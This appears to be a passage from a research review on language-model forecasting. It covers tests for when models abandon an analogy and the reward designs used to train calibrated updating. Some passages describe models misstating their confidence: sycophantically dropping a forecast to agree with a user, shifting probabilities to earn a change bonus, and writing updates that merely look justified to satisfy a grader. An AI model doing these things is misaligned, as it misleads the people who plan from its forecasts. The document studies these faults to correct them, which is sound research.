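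Two models that give the same answer can still revise it by different amounts. When Li and colleagues asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, Qwen3-8B gave the summary of earlier tosses as much weight as 13 tosses, while Qwen3.8-27B gave it as much as 107. Suppose both models say 0.50 and then see 12 heads in 16 tosses. With those weights, Qwen3-8B would move to 0.64 and Qwen3.8-27B to 0.53. The correct answer is 0.55, so Qwen3-8B would seem to revise too much and Qwen3.8-27B slightly too little. If they had seen the full list instead, the weights would have been 32 and 28 tosses, and the models would have moved to 0.58 and 0.59.

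Larger models were not consistently better. Nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters gave the 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when they were presented as a list, and 9 to 151 when they were presented as a summary. But when three of these models reasoned first and wrote down the counts, they gave the tosses a weight of 58 to 67 in either form. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55 to 73 per cent of the weight it gave the list.

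Outbreak reports can't be reduced to an exact count the way coin flips can. Still, replacing a series of reports with a summary could change how readily a model abandons its first analogy, even if its current forecast stays the same.

### A proposed test for analogies

A test for analogies could combine parts of these designs, as in the following proposal.

Tests should use events that are invented or that happened after the model's release. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that information about the outcome easily leaks into tests that use past events. When they limited a search for "wuhan" to pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only after the covid-19 pandemic began. They also warn that models may know about events after their official training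 cutoff. A model might therefore recognise the Fort Dix case even if the names in the reports were changed.

Each event would have eight dated reports. The first three would favour a familiar comparison, such as influenza, and the later ones would increasingly count against it. Before any model saw the reports, several specialists would independently estimate how likely each report would be if the event were like influenza, SARS, a limited transfer from animals, or none of these. Bayes' rule would then give the probability of each possibility after each report. The specialists would disagree, so the standard should be a range of acceptable times to switch comparisons. If their estimates led to different best comparisons after the last report, the researchers should discard the event.

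Half of the events would be controls, in which the first comparison remains the best. Later reports on these events would include surprising details that should make the first comparison less probable but not replace it. The controls would identify models that always switch comparisons. They would also address the selection problem Paleka and colleagues describe, which is that news reports cover things that happened more than things that did not. If every outbreak in the test were unusual, a model could learn to expect that. Some events would also include a report with no relevant information, to measure how much the model's answers change by chance.

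The researchers would present the reports in several orders, changing the dates to match. They would exclude reports whose meaning depends on their position, such as "still no cases abroad", which means more in June than in February. The final probabilities should be the same in every order. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) shows that reasoners give the first evidence too much influence when they use it to choose which of their initial probability estimates to keep and discard the rest. A model that discards comparisons too early should also give the first reports too much influence.

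Three versions of each test would separate the possible causes of a late switch:

- **Running conversation.** The reports arrive one at a time, and the model can see all its earlier answers.
- **Hidden answers.** The conversation is the same, but neutral text replaces the earlier answers.
- **Fresh prompt.** The model receives all the reports so far in one message.

If a model switches analogies later in the first version than in the second, its own answers are probably delaying the switch. A difference between the second and third versions would suggest that the way the reports arrive affects when the model switches.

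After each report, the model would first name the most similar past event in its own words. It would then see the list of comparisons, including "none of these", and give a probability for each. The list comes second because it might suggest a comparison the model would not have named on its own. The model would also make forecasts that depend on the comparison, such as the chance of a million infections and the share of patients who will die. In half of the runs, it would make these forecasts first, in case naming an event affects them.

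### Delay, false abandonment and leftover influence

**Delay** is the number of reports between when the evidence puts another comparison ahead for good and when the model does. It is negative if the model switches too soon. In the three-report outbreak, influenza falls behind for good only at the third report. A model that names SARS after the first report, influenza after the second and neither after the third has a delay of zero, because its earlier changes were correct and temporary. Researchers should also express delay in decibans, since waiting through three weak reports is a smaller mistake than ignoring one strong one.

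**False abandonment** is the share of control runs in which the model drops the first comparison while the evidence still favours it. Researchers need this figure alongside the delay, because a model that changes its comparison after every report will rarely be late. They should also check the probabilities, because the comparison a model ranks first can change when its probability falls only from 0.51 to 0.49.

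**Leftover influence** is the extent to which the old comparison still affects the forecasts after the model has named a new one:

leftover influence = (forecast after switching − fresh forecast) ÷ (forecast before switching − fresh forecast)

The fresh forecast comes from runs in which the same model reads all the reports in one message and names the same new comparison. Suppose the model originally gave a 0.69 chance of a million infections, the fresh forecast is 0.46, and the model gives 0.60 after switching to the new comparison. The leftover influence is (0.60 − 0.46) ÷ (0.69 − 0.46), or 0.61, so most of the gap between the original and fresh forecasts remains, whereas a value of zero would mean that none did. The old comparison may still deserve some probability, but the fresh forecast already includes that. The measure works only when the two comparisons lead to clearly different forecasts,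 because otherwise the denominator is close to zero.

Invented events would probably be tidier than real ones, and a model might realise it was being tested and expect a twist. A smaller set of real events from after the model's release would help show whether the results hold outside invented cases, although researchers would have to wait for the outcomes.

Computing should cost little. Testing 40 events in three versions and three orders, with ten repeats of each, would take 3,600 runs per model. Akke and colleagues made about 100,000 model calls for roughly $2,400. The specialists' time would be a bigger obstacle. With 40 events, eight reports per event and four possible comparisons per report, each specialist would have to estimate 1,280 likelihoods.

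## Whether training can reward a timely change of comparison

If a test showed that a model drops its analogies too late, its developer would want to correct this through training. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training makes attempts with higher rewards more likely. No published study appears to have rewarded a model for replacing an analogy at the right time. Several have rewarded accurate probabilities or well-kept records of evidence, the closest available substitutes.

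### Scoring every day

Suppose two forecasters follow the same question for ten days. Both start at 0.2 and finish at 0.8, but one moves after day 3 and the other after day 8. The event happens. On the last day both have a Brier score of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, so a reward for the final forecast treats them as equals. Their ten-day averages are very different:

- Moving after day 3: (3 × 0.64 + 7 × 0.04) ÷ 10 = 0.22
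- Moving after day 8: (8 × 0.64 + 2 × 0.04) ÷ 10 = 0.52

Lower scores are better, so the average favours the forecaster who moved sooner. But if the event had not happened, it would have favoured the other forecaster, by 0.16 to 0.46. On a single event, the better score goes to whoever spent more days leaning towards the actual outcome, which may have been luck.

Over many events the luck averages out. If the evidence justifies a probability *q* and the forecaster reports *p*, the expected Brier score is

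*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. An honest forecast therefore gets the best expected score, and a scoring rule with this property is called proper. Suppose the decisive evidence arrives on day 3 and justifies 0.8 from then on. Staying at 0.2 until after day 8 adds 0.6² = 0.36 to the expected score on each of five days, or 0.18 to the ten-day average. If the evidence arrives on day 8 instead, moving to 0.8 after day 3 adds the same 0.18. Changing too early therefore worsens the average as much as changing equally late.

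One day's forecast does not affect the next day's score, so the best strategy is to report an honest belief every day. *AlphaBet* proves a version of this for agents that do their own research. The paper divides an agent's shortfall into the part due to evidence the agent failed to find and the part due to misjudging the evidence it found.

### Rewards that discourage honesty

A developer who wanted models to be more open-minded might add a bonus for changing a forecast, say 0.2 times the size of the change. A forecaster at 0.30 who receives an irrelevant report should stay there. Moving to 0.40 would worsen the expected score by 0.01 but earn a bonus of 0.02, so the forecaster would gain by changing its forecast for no reason. A penalty of the same size would cause the opposite fault. A forecaster whose belief rose from 0.30 to 0.38 would do best to stay at 0.30, and one whose belief rose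 from 0.30 to 0.80 would do best to report 0.70.

Rewarding only correct answers also distorts probabilities. *SanSi* (2026), which trains a model to choose between options, explains that such a reward is maximized by putting all the probability on the most likely option. After the first report in the invented outbreak, a model trained this way would give SARS a probability of 1, when the evidence supports 0.52. *SanSi* corrects this by subtracting the probability the model gave its chosen option from the reward, so that on average training optimizes the Brier score.

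The way training scales rewards can also affect a model's forecasts. In GRPO, a popular training method, a model makes several attempts at the same question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each reward by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.80 and the attempts vary slightly around that. The spread of rewards is about four times as large when the event doesn't happen as when it does, so dividing by the spread gives the cases where it doesn't happen a quarter of their proper influence. By the formula in *AlphaBet*, training would then push the model towards 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.05), or 0.94.

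*AlphaBet* also tested this and found that, with the division, the model's probabilities got worse during training. The accuracy of its top answers hardly changed, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the decline.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) also omits a common penalty for moving away from the original model, because the penalty would trade forecast quality for similarity to that model.

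### Practising on past events

Waiting for events to finish would make training very slow, so researchers replay old ones. Ye and colleagues built Forecast-Dojo, the source of the repeated forecasts described earlier, for both training and testing. It contains 1,568 events from Polymarket and 18.8 million dated news articles. The outcomes are already recorded, so the program can score each forecast at once.

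*AlphaBet* used 1,028 of these events to train GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters. All of them happened after the model's release, so it could not have memorised the results. On each date, the model searched for news, read articles, ran calculations if needed, and gave a probability for every outcome. Its reward was based on the Brier score for that date.

| Version of GLM-4.5-Air | Brier score on later events |
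|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.731 |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 |
| Trained on several dates, with a notebook carried between them | 0.630 |
| Trained on several dates, starting afresh each time | 0.626 |

For comparison, equal probabilities for every outcome scored 0.771 on these events and market prices scored 0.498. The advantage of training on several dates was largest for early forecasts, at 0.072 when more than two weeks remained, compared with 0.017 in the last three days. That is encouraging because early forecasts depend most on a first comparison. But training on several dates also gave the model nearly four times as many different examples, which may account for some of the gain.

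The best version never saw its earlier forecasts, so it learned to judge the evidence available on a given date but had no practice revising an answer. The version with a notebook did practice revising, but its reward on each date depended only on that date's forecast. A note such as "like 1918, unless no cases appear abroad by June" could therefore improve later forecasts without raising the reward for the date when the model wrote it. *AlphaBet* suggests that this may be why the notebook did not help.

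In another experiment, the trained and untrained models received the same articles. The trained model's Brier score was better by about 0.06, but it was still better by 0.035 when neither model had articles. More than half of its advantage may therefore have come from better starting probabilities, and the rest from better use of the evidence.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) trained models on questions without a list of answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. Answering such questions is closer to naming an analogy than choosing from a list is, because the model has to think of the answer itself. One language model wrote questions from about 248,000 news articles. Another removed unclear questions and hints about the answer, which left about 52,000 questions. The model being trained then gave an answer and its estimate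 of the probability that the answer was right.

The researchers compared three rewards. Rewarding only accuracy produced probabilities that scored worse than giving every answer a probability of zero. Rewarding only a version of the Brier score made the model answer "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40 per cent of the time, because difficult guesses earned very little. An honest guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right had an expected reward of only 0.01, compared with zero for "Unknown". Adding a point for a correct answer raised that to 0.11, and "Unknown" fell to about 4 per cent of answers. Unlike a bonus for changing the comparison, this bonus gives the model no reason to misstate its confidence, because it does not depend on the stated probability.

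For a novel event, it may be correct to give every specific comparison a low probability. So a model rewarded only for the accuracy of its probabilities could learn to answer "nothing like this has happened before" and stop looking for a better analogy.

Chandak and colleagues supplied the articles during training, so their model did not learn to search. When *AlphaBet* applied their method to GLM-4.5-Air, the model made fewer searches and its Brier score on Forecast-Dojo was 0.765, no better than without training.

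Ye and colleagues also trained a smaller model to imitate a larger one, without using a reward. Its Brier score improved substantially, from 0.924 to 0.749. However, the model started out much worse than a forecast of equal probabilities and ended up only slightly better than one.

### Rewarding what the evidence supported

Rewards based on outcomes are noisy. A calibrated forecast of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04 four times in five and 0.64 otherwise, although the forecaster's judgement is equally good in both cases. In a simulation, researchers can calculate the correct probability and reward the model for being close to it, which removes this noise.

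In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on tables of invented data, descriptions of the weather and clinical notes. In each case they knew the exact probability that the evidence supported. They trained the copies to report that probability, to make the best decision given how serious each kind of mistake would be, or to do both. In the weather task, the decision was whether to issue a hail warning.

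Training improved the copies' probabilities or their decisions, depending on which the researchers rewarded. Copies trained on probabilities improved much less in their decisions when the researchers asked for those in a separate conversation, and copies trained on decisions hardly improved in their stated probabilities. When the researchers rewarded both, probabilities and decisions both improved.

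A related method, Bayesian teaching, trains a model to imitate a program that applies Bayes' rule. Linlu Qiu and colleagues tested it on flight recommendations in a 2026 *Nature Communications* paper. In each of five rounds, an assistant picks one of three flights for a user, then sees which one the user wanted. The assistant must infer the user's hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time from the user's choices. The researchers trained one version of a model to copy the Bayesian program's recommendations and another on the user's actual choices.

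Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, found that the version of Gemma 2 9B that copied the program agreed with it 84 per cent of the time on new cases. The version trained on the user's choices agreed 69 per cent of the time, and the untrained model did little better than chance (33 per cent). This measure favours the version that copied the program, so the two trained versions' mistakes are more informative. When the version that copied the program disagreed with it, it gave an average probability of 52 per cent to the program's second choice and 17 per cent to its last. The version trained on the user's choices gave them 48 and 26 per cent, so its mistakes were less sensible.

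If a developer labelled every stage of the invented outbreak with the final answer, "neither", the model would learn to abandon influenza before it had a reason to. Training it to copy the Bayesian program instead would also teach it to switch provisionally to SARS and back.

Flight choices always follow the same few rules, though, while novel events do not. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, created more varied practice in three steps:

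1. A language model writes a short scenario, such as a series of matches between players of unknown strength, and some questions about it.
2. A language model turns the scenario into a program that states how the hidden facts produce the observations.
3. The program calculates a probability for each possible answer, and a smaller model learns to reproduce the whole set of probabilities.

They produced 14,912 scenarios about sport, health and general subjects. For testing, they held back entire patterns of evidence, such as a player who loses only once. The trained models' estimates were closer to the programs' answers than the untrained models' were, even on the held-back patterns.

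In an additional test, Zhang and colleagues altered a scenario step by step so that a player looked increasingly strong. The untrained model's estimate levelled off near the end, while the trained one's kept rising by 1 to 2 per cent a step, closer to the program's answer. The levelling off resembles the underreaction that would keep a model attached to an old analogy. But the test used only one scenario, and the calculated probabilities depend on the accuracy of the programs, so if a program leaves out the right explanation, the model learns to leave it out too.

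### Calibration without knowledge

Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3 on their biology hypotheses, 32,000 from each of three fields, and called the resulting models Ibis0. They based the reward on the Brier score, giving the model 1 minus the squared error for each probability it stated. Only the version that answered without reasoning updated by about the right amount.

A second version of Ibis0, which produced a probability directly instead of writing one, used a different proper scoring rule. It had the best Brier score, 0.177, but it still overreacted to individual results and overweighted the first result more than the other versions did. A model can therefore have a good average score on its final probabilities without revising them well along the way.

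To test transfer, the researchers trained this second version on two fields and tested it on the third. It kept 70.0 per cent of its performance when the new field was drug experiments, but only 26.3 per cent when it was human genetics. Its stated probabilities still roughly matched how often hypotheses were true (calibration), but its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones (discrimination) did not carry over.

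Even the transfer of calibration may be less impressive than it sounds, because half of the hypotheses in every field were true, and a model could have learned that rate and applied it to the new field. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also did not run the transfer test on the versions trained with the Brier reward.

If the same thing happened with novel events, training might make a model suitably unsure about its analogy without making it better at finding the right one. That would still be useful, because a model that gives the 1918 analogy a probability of 0.3 is easier to correct than one that gives it 0.9.

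Better probabilities did not by themselves lead to better choices of experiment. When Igoe and colleagues asked Ibis0 which experiment to look at next, it did no better than untrained models. It gained about 2.5 times as much information from the first experiment as the best frontier model only when a separate procedure used its probabilities to calculate how informative each option would be. An agent might likewise rate its analogy as doubtful and still not search for the report that would settle whether the analogy holds.

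### Rewarding a written record

If a model writes down its beliefs, training can also reward those. Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, had models replace the history of a task with a written summary. After each observation, the model updates the summary, then chooses its next action from the summary alone. When the researchers tried this with frontier models, without training them further, errors in a summary often passed into later ones. The models corrected themselves if a later observation contradicted the error, but by then they had wasted turns.

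The remedy was belief grading, in which the model writes several alternative summaries at each step, a program grades them, and training favours the better ones. In a game about finding a three-character code, the program listed the characters still possible in each position and gave a summary 1 point if it matched this list exactly and 0 otherwise. It stopped grading after the first error so that later summaries did not lose points for a mistake carried over from an earlier one.

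This training graded each update to the model's summary, so a summary that kept a possibility after the evidence had ruled it out lost points immediately. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 9.0 wrong guesses per game, compared with 10.8 when only the result of the game earned a reward and 9.7 when it was trained with the full history in view.

Few real tasks have an exact list of what remains possible. For a programming task, Lidayan and colleagues instead graded how well the model could reconstruct the latest observation from its new summary. This raised the share of tests its programs passed from 45.5 to 47.9 per cent, compared with 51.9 per cent for a model that kept the full history. In an outbreak, this grade would reward a summary for preserving a report that conflicts with the 1918 comparison, but it could not measure how much weight the report deserved.

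In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade a forecasting agent. At each stage, the agent searches for evidence on one aspect of a question, then records its probabilities, the evidence, its past searches and what to look for next. It starts the next stage with only that record. The grader scores each stage without access to the outcome. Among other things, it checks whether changes in probability reflect the evidence, and it accepts an unchanged forecast if nothing new justified a change. A serious fault, such as an invented fact, earns −1 whatever the other scores.

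This method comes closest to rewarding a timely change directly. Training improved the Brier score of the better of two versions from 0.192 to 0.151 on one set of questions and from 0.162 to 0.147 on another. Market prices scored 0.134 on the second set, which had only 126 questions. The method depends on dividing the work into stages. When the researchers gave one grade to a whole run with no written record, one of the two trained versions did worse on the second set than the untrained model.

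Chai and colleagues justify ignoring outcomes by noting that agents that made reasoning errors predicted events about as well as agents that did not. They conclude that outcomes cannot reveal bad reasoning, but many of the errors may have made little difference to the predictions. A model trained by a grader that ignores outcomes could learn to write updates that look justified, so its forecasts still need checking against real outcomes.

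### Rewarding a model for waiting

Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, trained agents to wait until they had enough evidence before answering. In one task, an object is under one of four cups and the agent lifts them one at a time. If the first two are empty, the object could be under either of the others. The agent is rewarded for doing what the evidence supports, because rewarding only correct answers would also reward lucky guesses. Guessing after two empty cups therefore scores about −7 even if the guess is correct, while lifting another cup scores about 0.

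On three sets of tasks, training raised the share of runs in which agents had enough evidence when they answered from 8 to 51 per cent, from 0.4 to 12 per cent, and from 36 to 74 per cent. With the same amount of evidence, trained agents were no more accurate than untrained ones, so the improvement came from waiting. This supports the view that models often do badly because they answer too early.

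The agents also wrote down which answers they still considered possible. The reward did not depend on these lists, and training did not make them consistently more accurate. But the agents did begin to act on their lists after training, rarely answering while a list still contained several possibilities and the evidence was insufficient.

### From probabilities to analogies

A shortage of examples is one obstacle to using any of these methods to teach a model to replace a comparison with 1918 at the right time. In 1976 there were only three usable cases of a new influenza strain. News can supply thousands of forecasting questions, but most concern familiar kinds of event, such as elections and appointments. Forecast-Dojo also excludes events with little trading or too little news coverage, which probably removes some of the most unusual ones.

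Researchers can simulate many events with known answers, but they have to decide what the possible answers are. A model trained only on simulated influenza-like and SARS-like outbreaks would learn to choose between those two. To prepare it for a third kind, researchers would have to include some events whose patterns match none of the familiar cases. They would also have to hold back other patterns for testing, as Zhang and colleagues did.

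Real events also lack a correct analogy that could serve as a training label. An outbreak ends with a count of deaths, but nobody officially decides whether it was "like 1918". Developers can reward accurate forecasts of measurable outcomes such as deaths, but a model could learn to forecast few deaths while still writing that the outbreak resembles 1918. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewarding outcomes alone may teach models to rely on base rates, and that rewarding a single outcome can produce reasoning that merely rationalises it.

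In the experiments with exactly known probabilities, Sun and colleagues improved probabilities without a matching improvement in decisions, and Sin and colleagues improved actions without making the written beliefs consistently more accurate. A reward for something else might likewise leave a written analogy unaffected. That would matter to people who plan from the analogy and never look at the probability.

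One solution would be to reward each part of the answer separately. After each report, the model would give a probability to each comparison class, name its main comparison, and then make forecasts. Training would score the probabilities and forecasts with proper scoring rules, and reward the named comparison if it was the class the model had just rated most probable. Sun and colleagues used a similar arrangement for probabilities and decisions. They applied each reward only to the answer it concerned, so the model could not gain by adjusting its probability to suit its decision. The decisions improved most when the test followed the same two-step conversation as the training, so the habit might not appear when a user simply asks what an outbreak resembles.

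### Learning to change too often

Training against late changes could produce a model that changes its comparison too readily. A proper scoring rule discourages this on average, but only if the training events resemble the ones the model will later face. Suppose a report is twice as likely when the first comparison is wrong as when it is right. If first comparisons fail in half of the later events, the model should put the probability of failure at 67 per cent after seeing the report. But if they failed in 90 per cent of the training events, a model that has learned that rate will put it at 95 per cent.

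Forecasting data may already be skewed toward events in which news matters. Ye and colleagues removed events whose market prices stayed nearly flat, and they preferred forecast dates on which prices had moved a lot. Those choices make sense for a test of updating, but a model trained on such events could learn to expect news to be important. Including events in which the first comparison still holds after some surprising reports would balance the training, as it would balance the test for false abandonment.

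The habit of changing is also hard to train away across tasks. Park and colleagues greatly reduced it on the task used in training, but only slightly on others.

A user's disagreement with a model's comparison may or may not be evidence. A doctor who has seen the patients deserves more weight than a user who just says that the comparison is wrong. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o changed its answers far too readily when an invented adviser disagreed. If a model estimates a probability of 0.8 but reports 0.4 to agree with a user who has offered no new information, its expected Brier score gets worse by 0.4² = 0.16.

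A model can learn from that penalty to hold firm only if such objections occur during training. In Forecast-Dojo and *AlphaBet* the agent works alone with news articles, so its forecasts could improve while it remained just as likely to give way to a user. If its developer also rewarded answers that users liked, and users liked agreement, the second reward could undo the effect of the first. Developers could train the model on pairs of conversations in which a user objects in the same words but presents a new laboratory result in only one, and score the model's probabilities in both.
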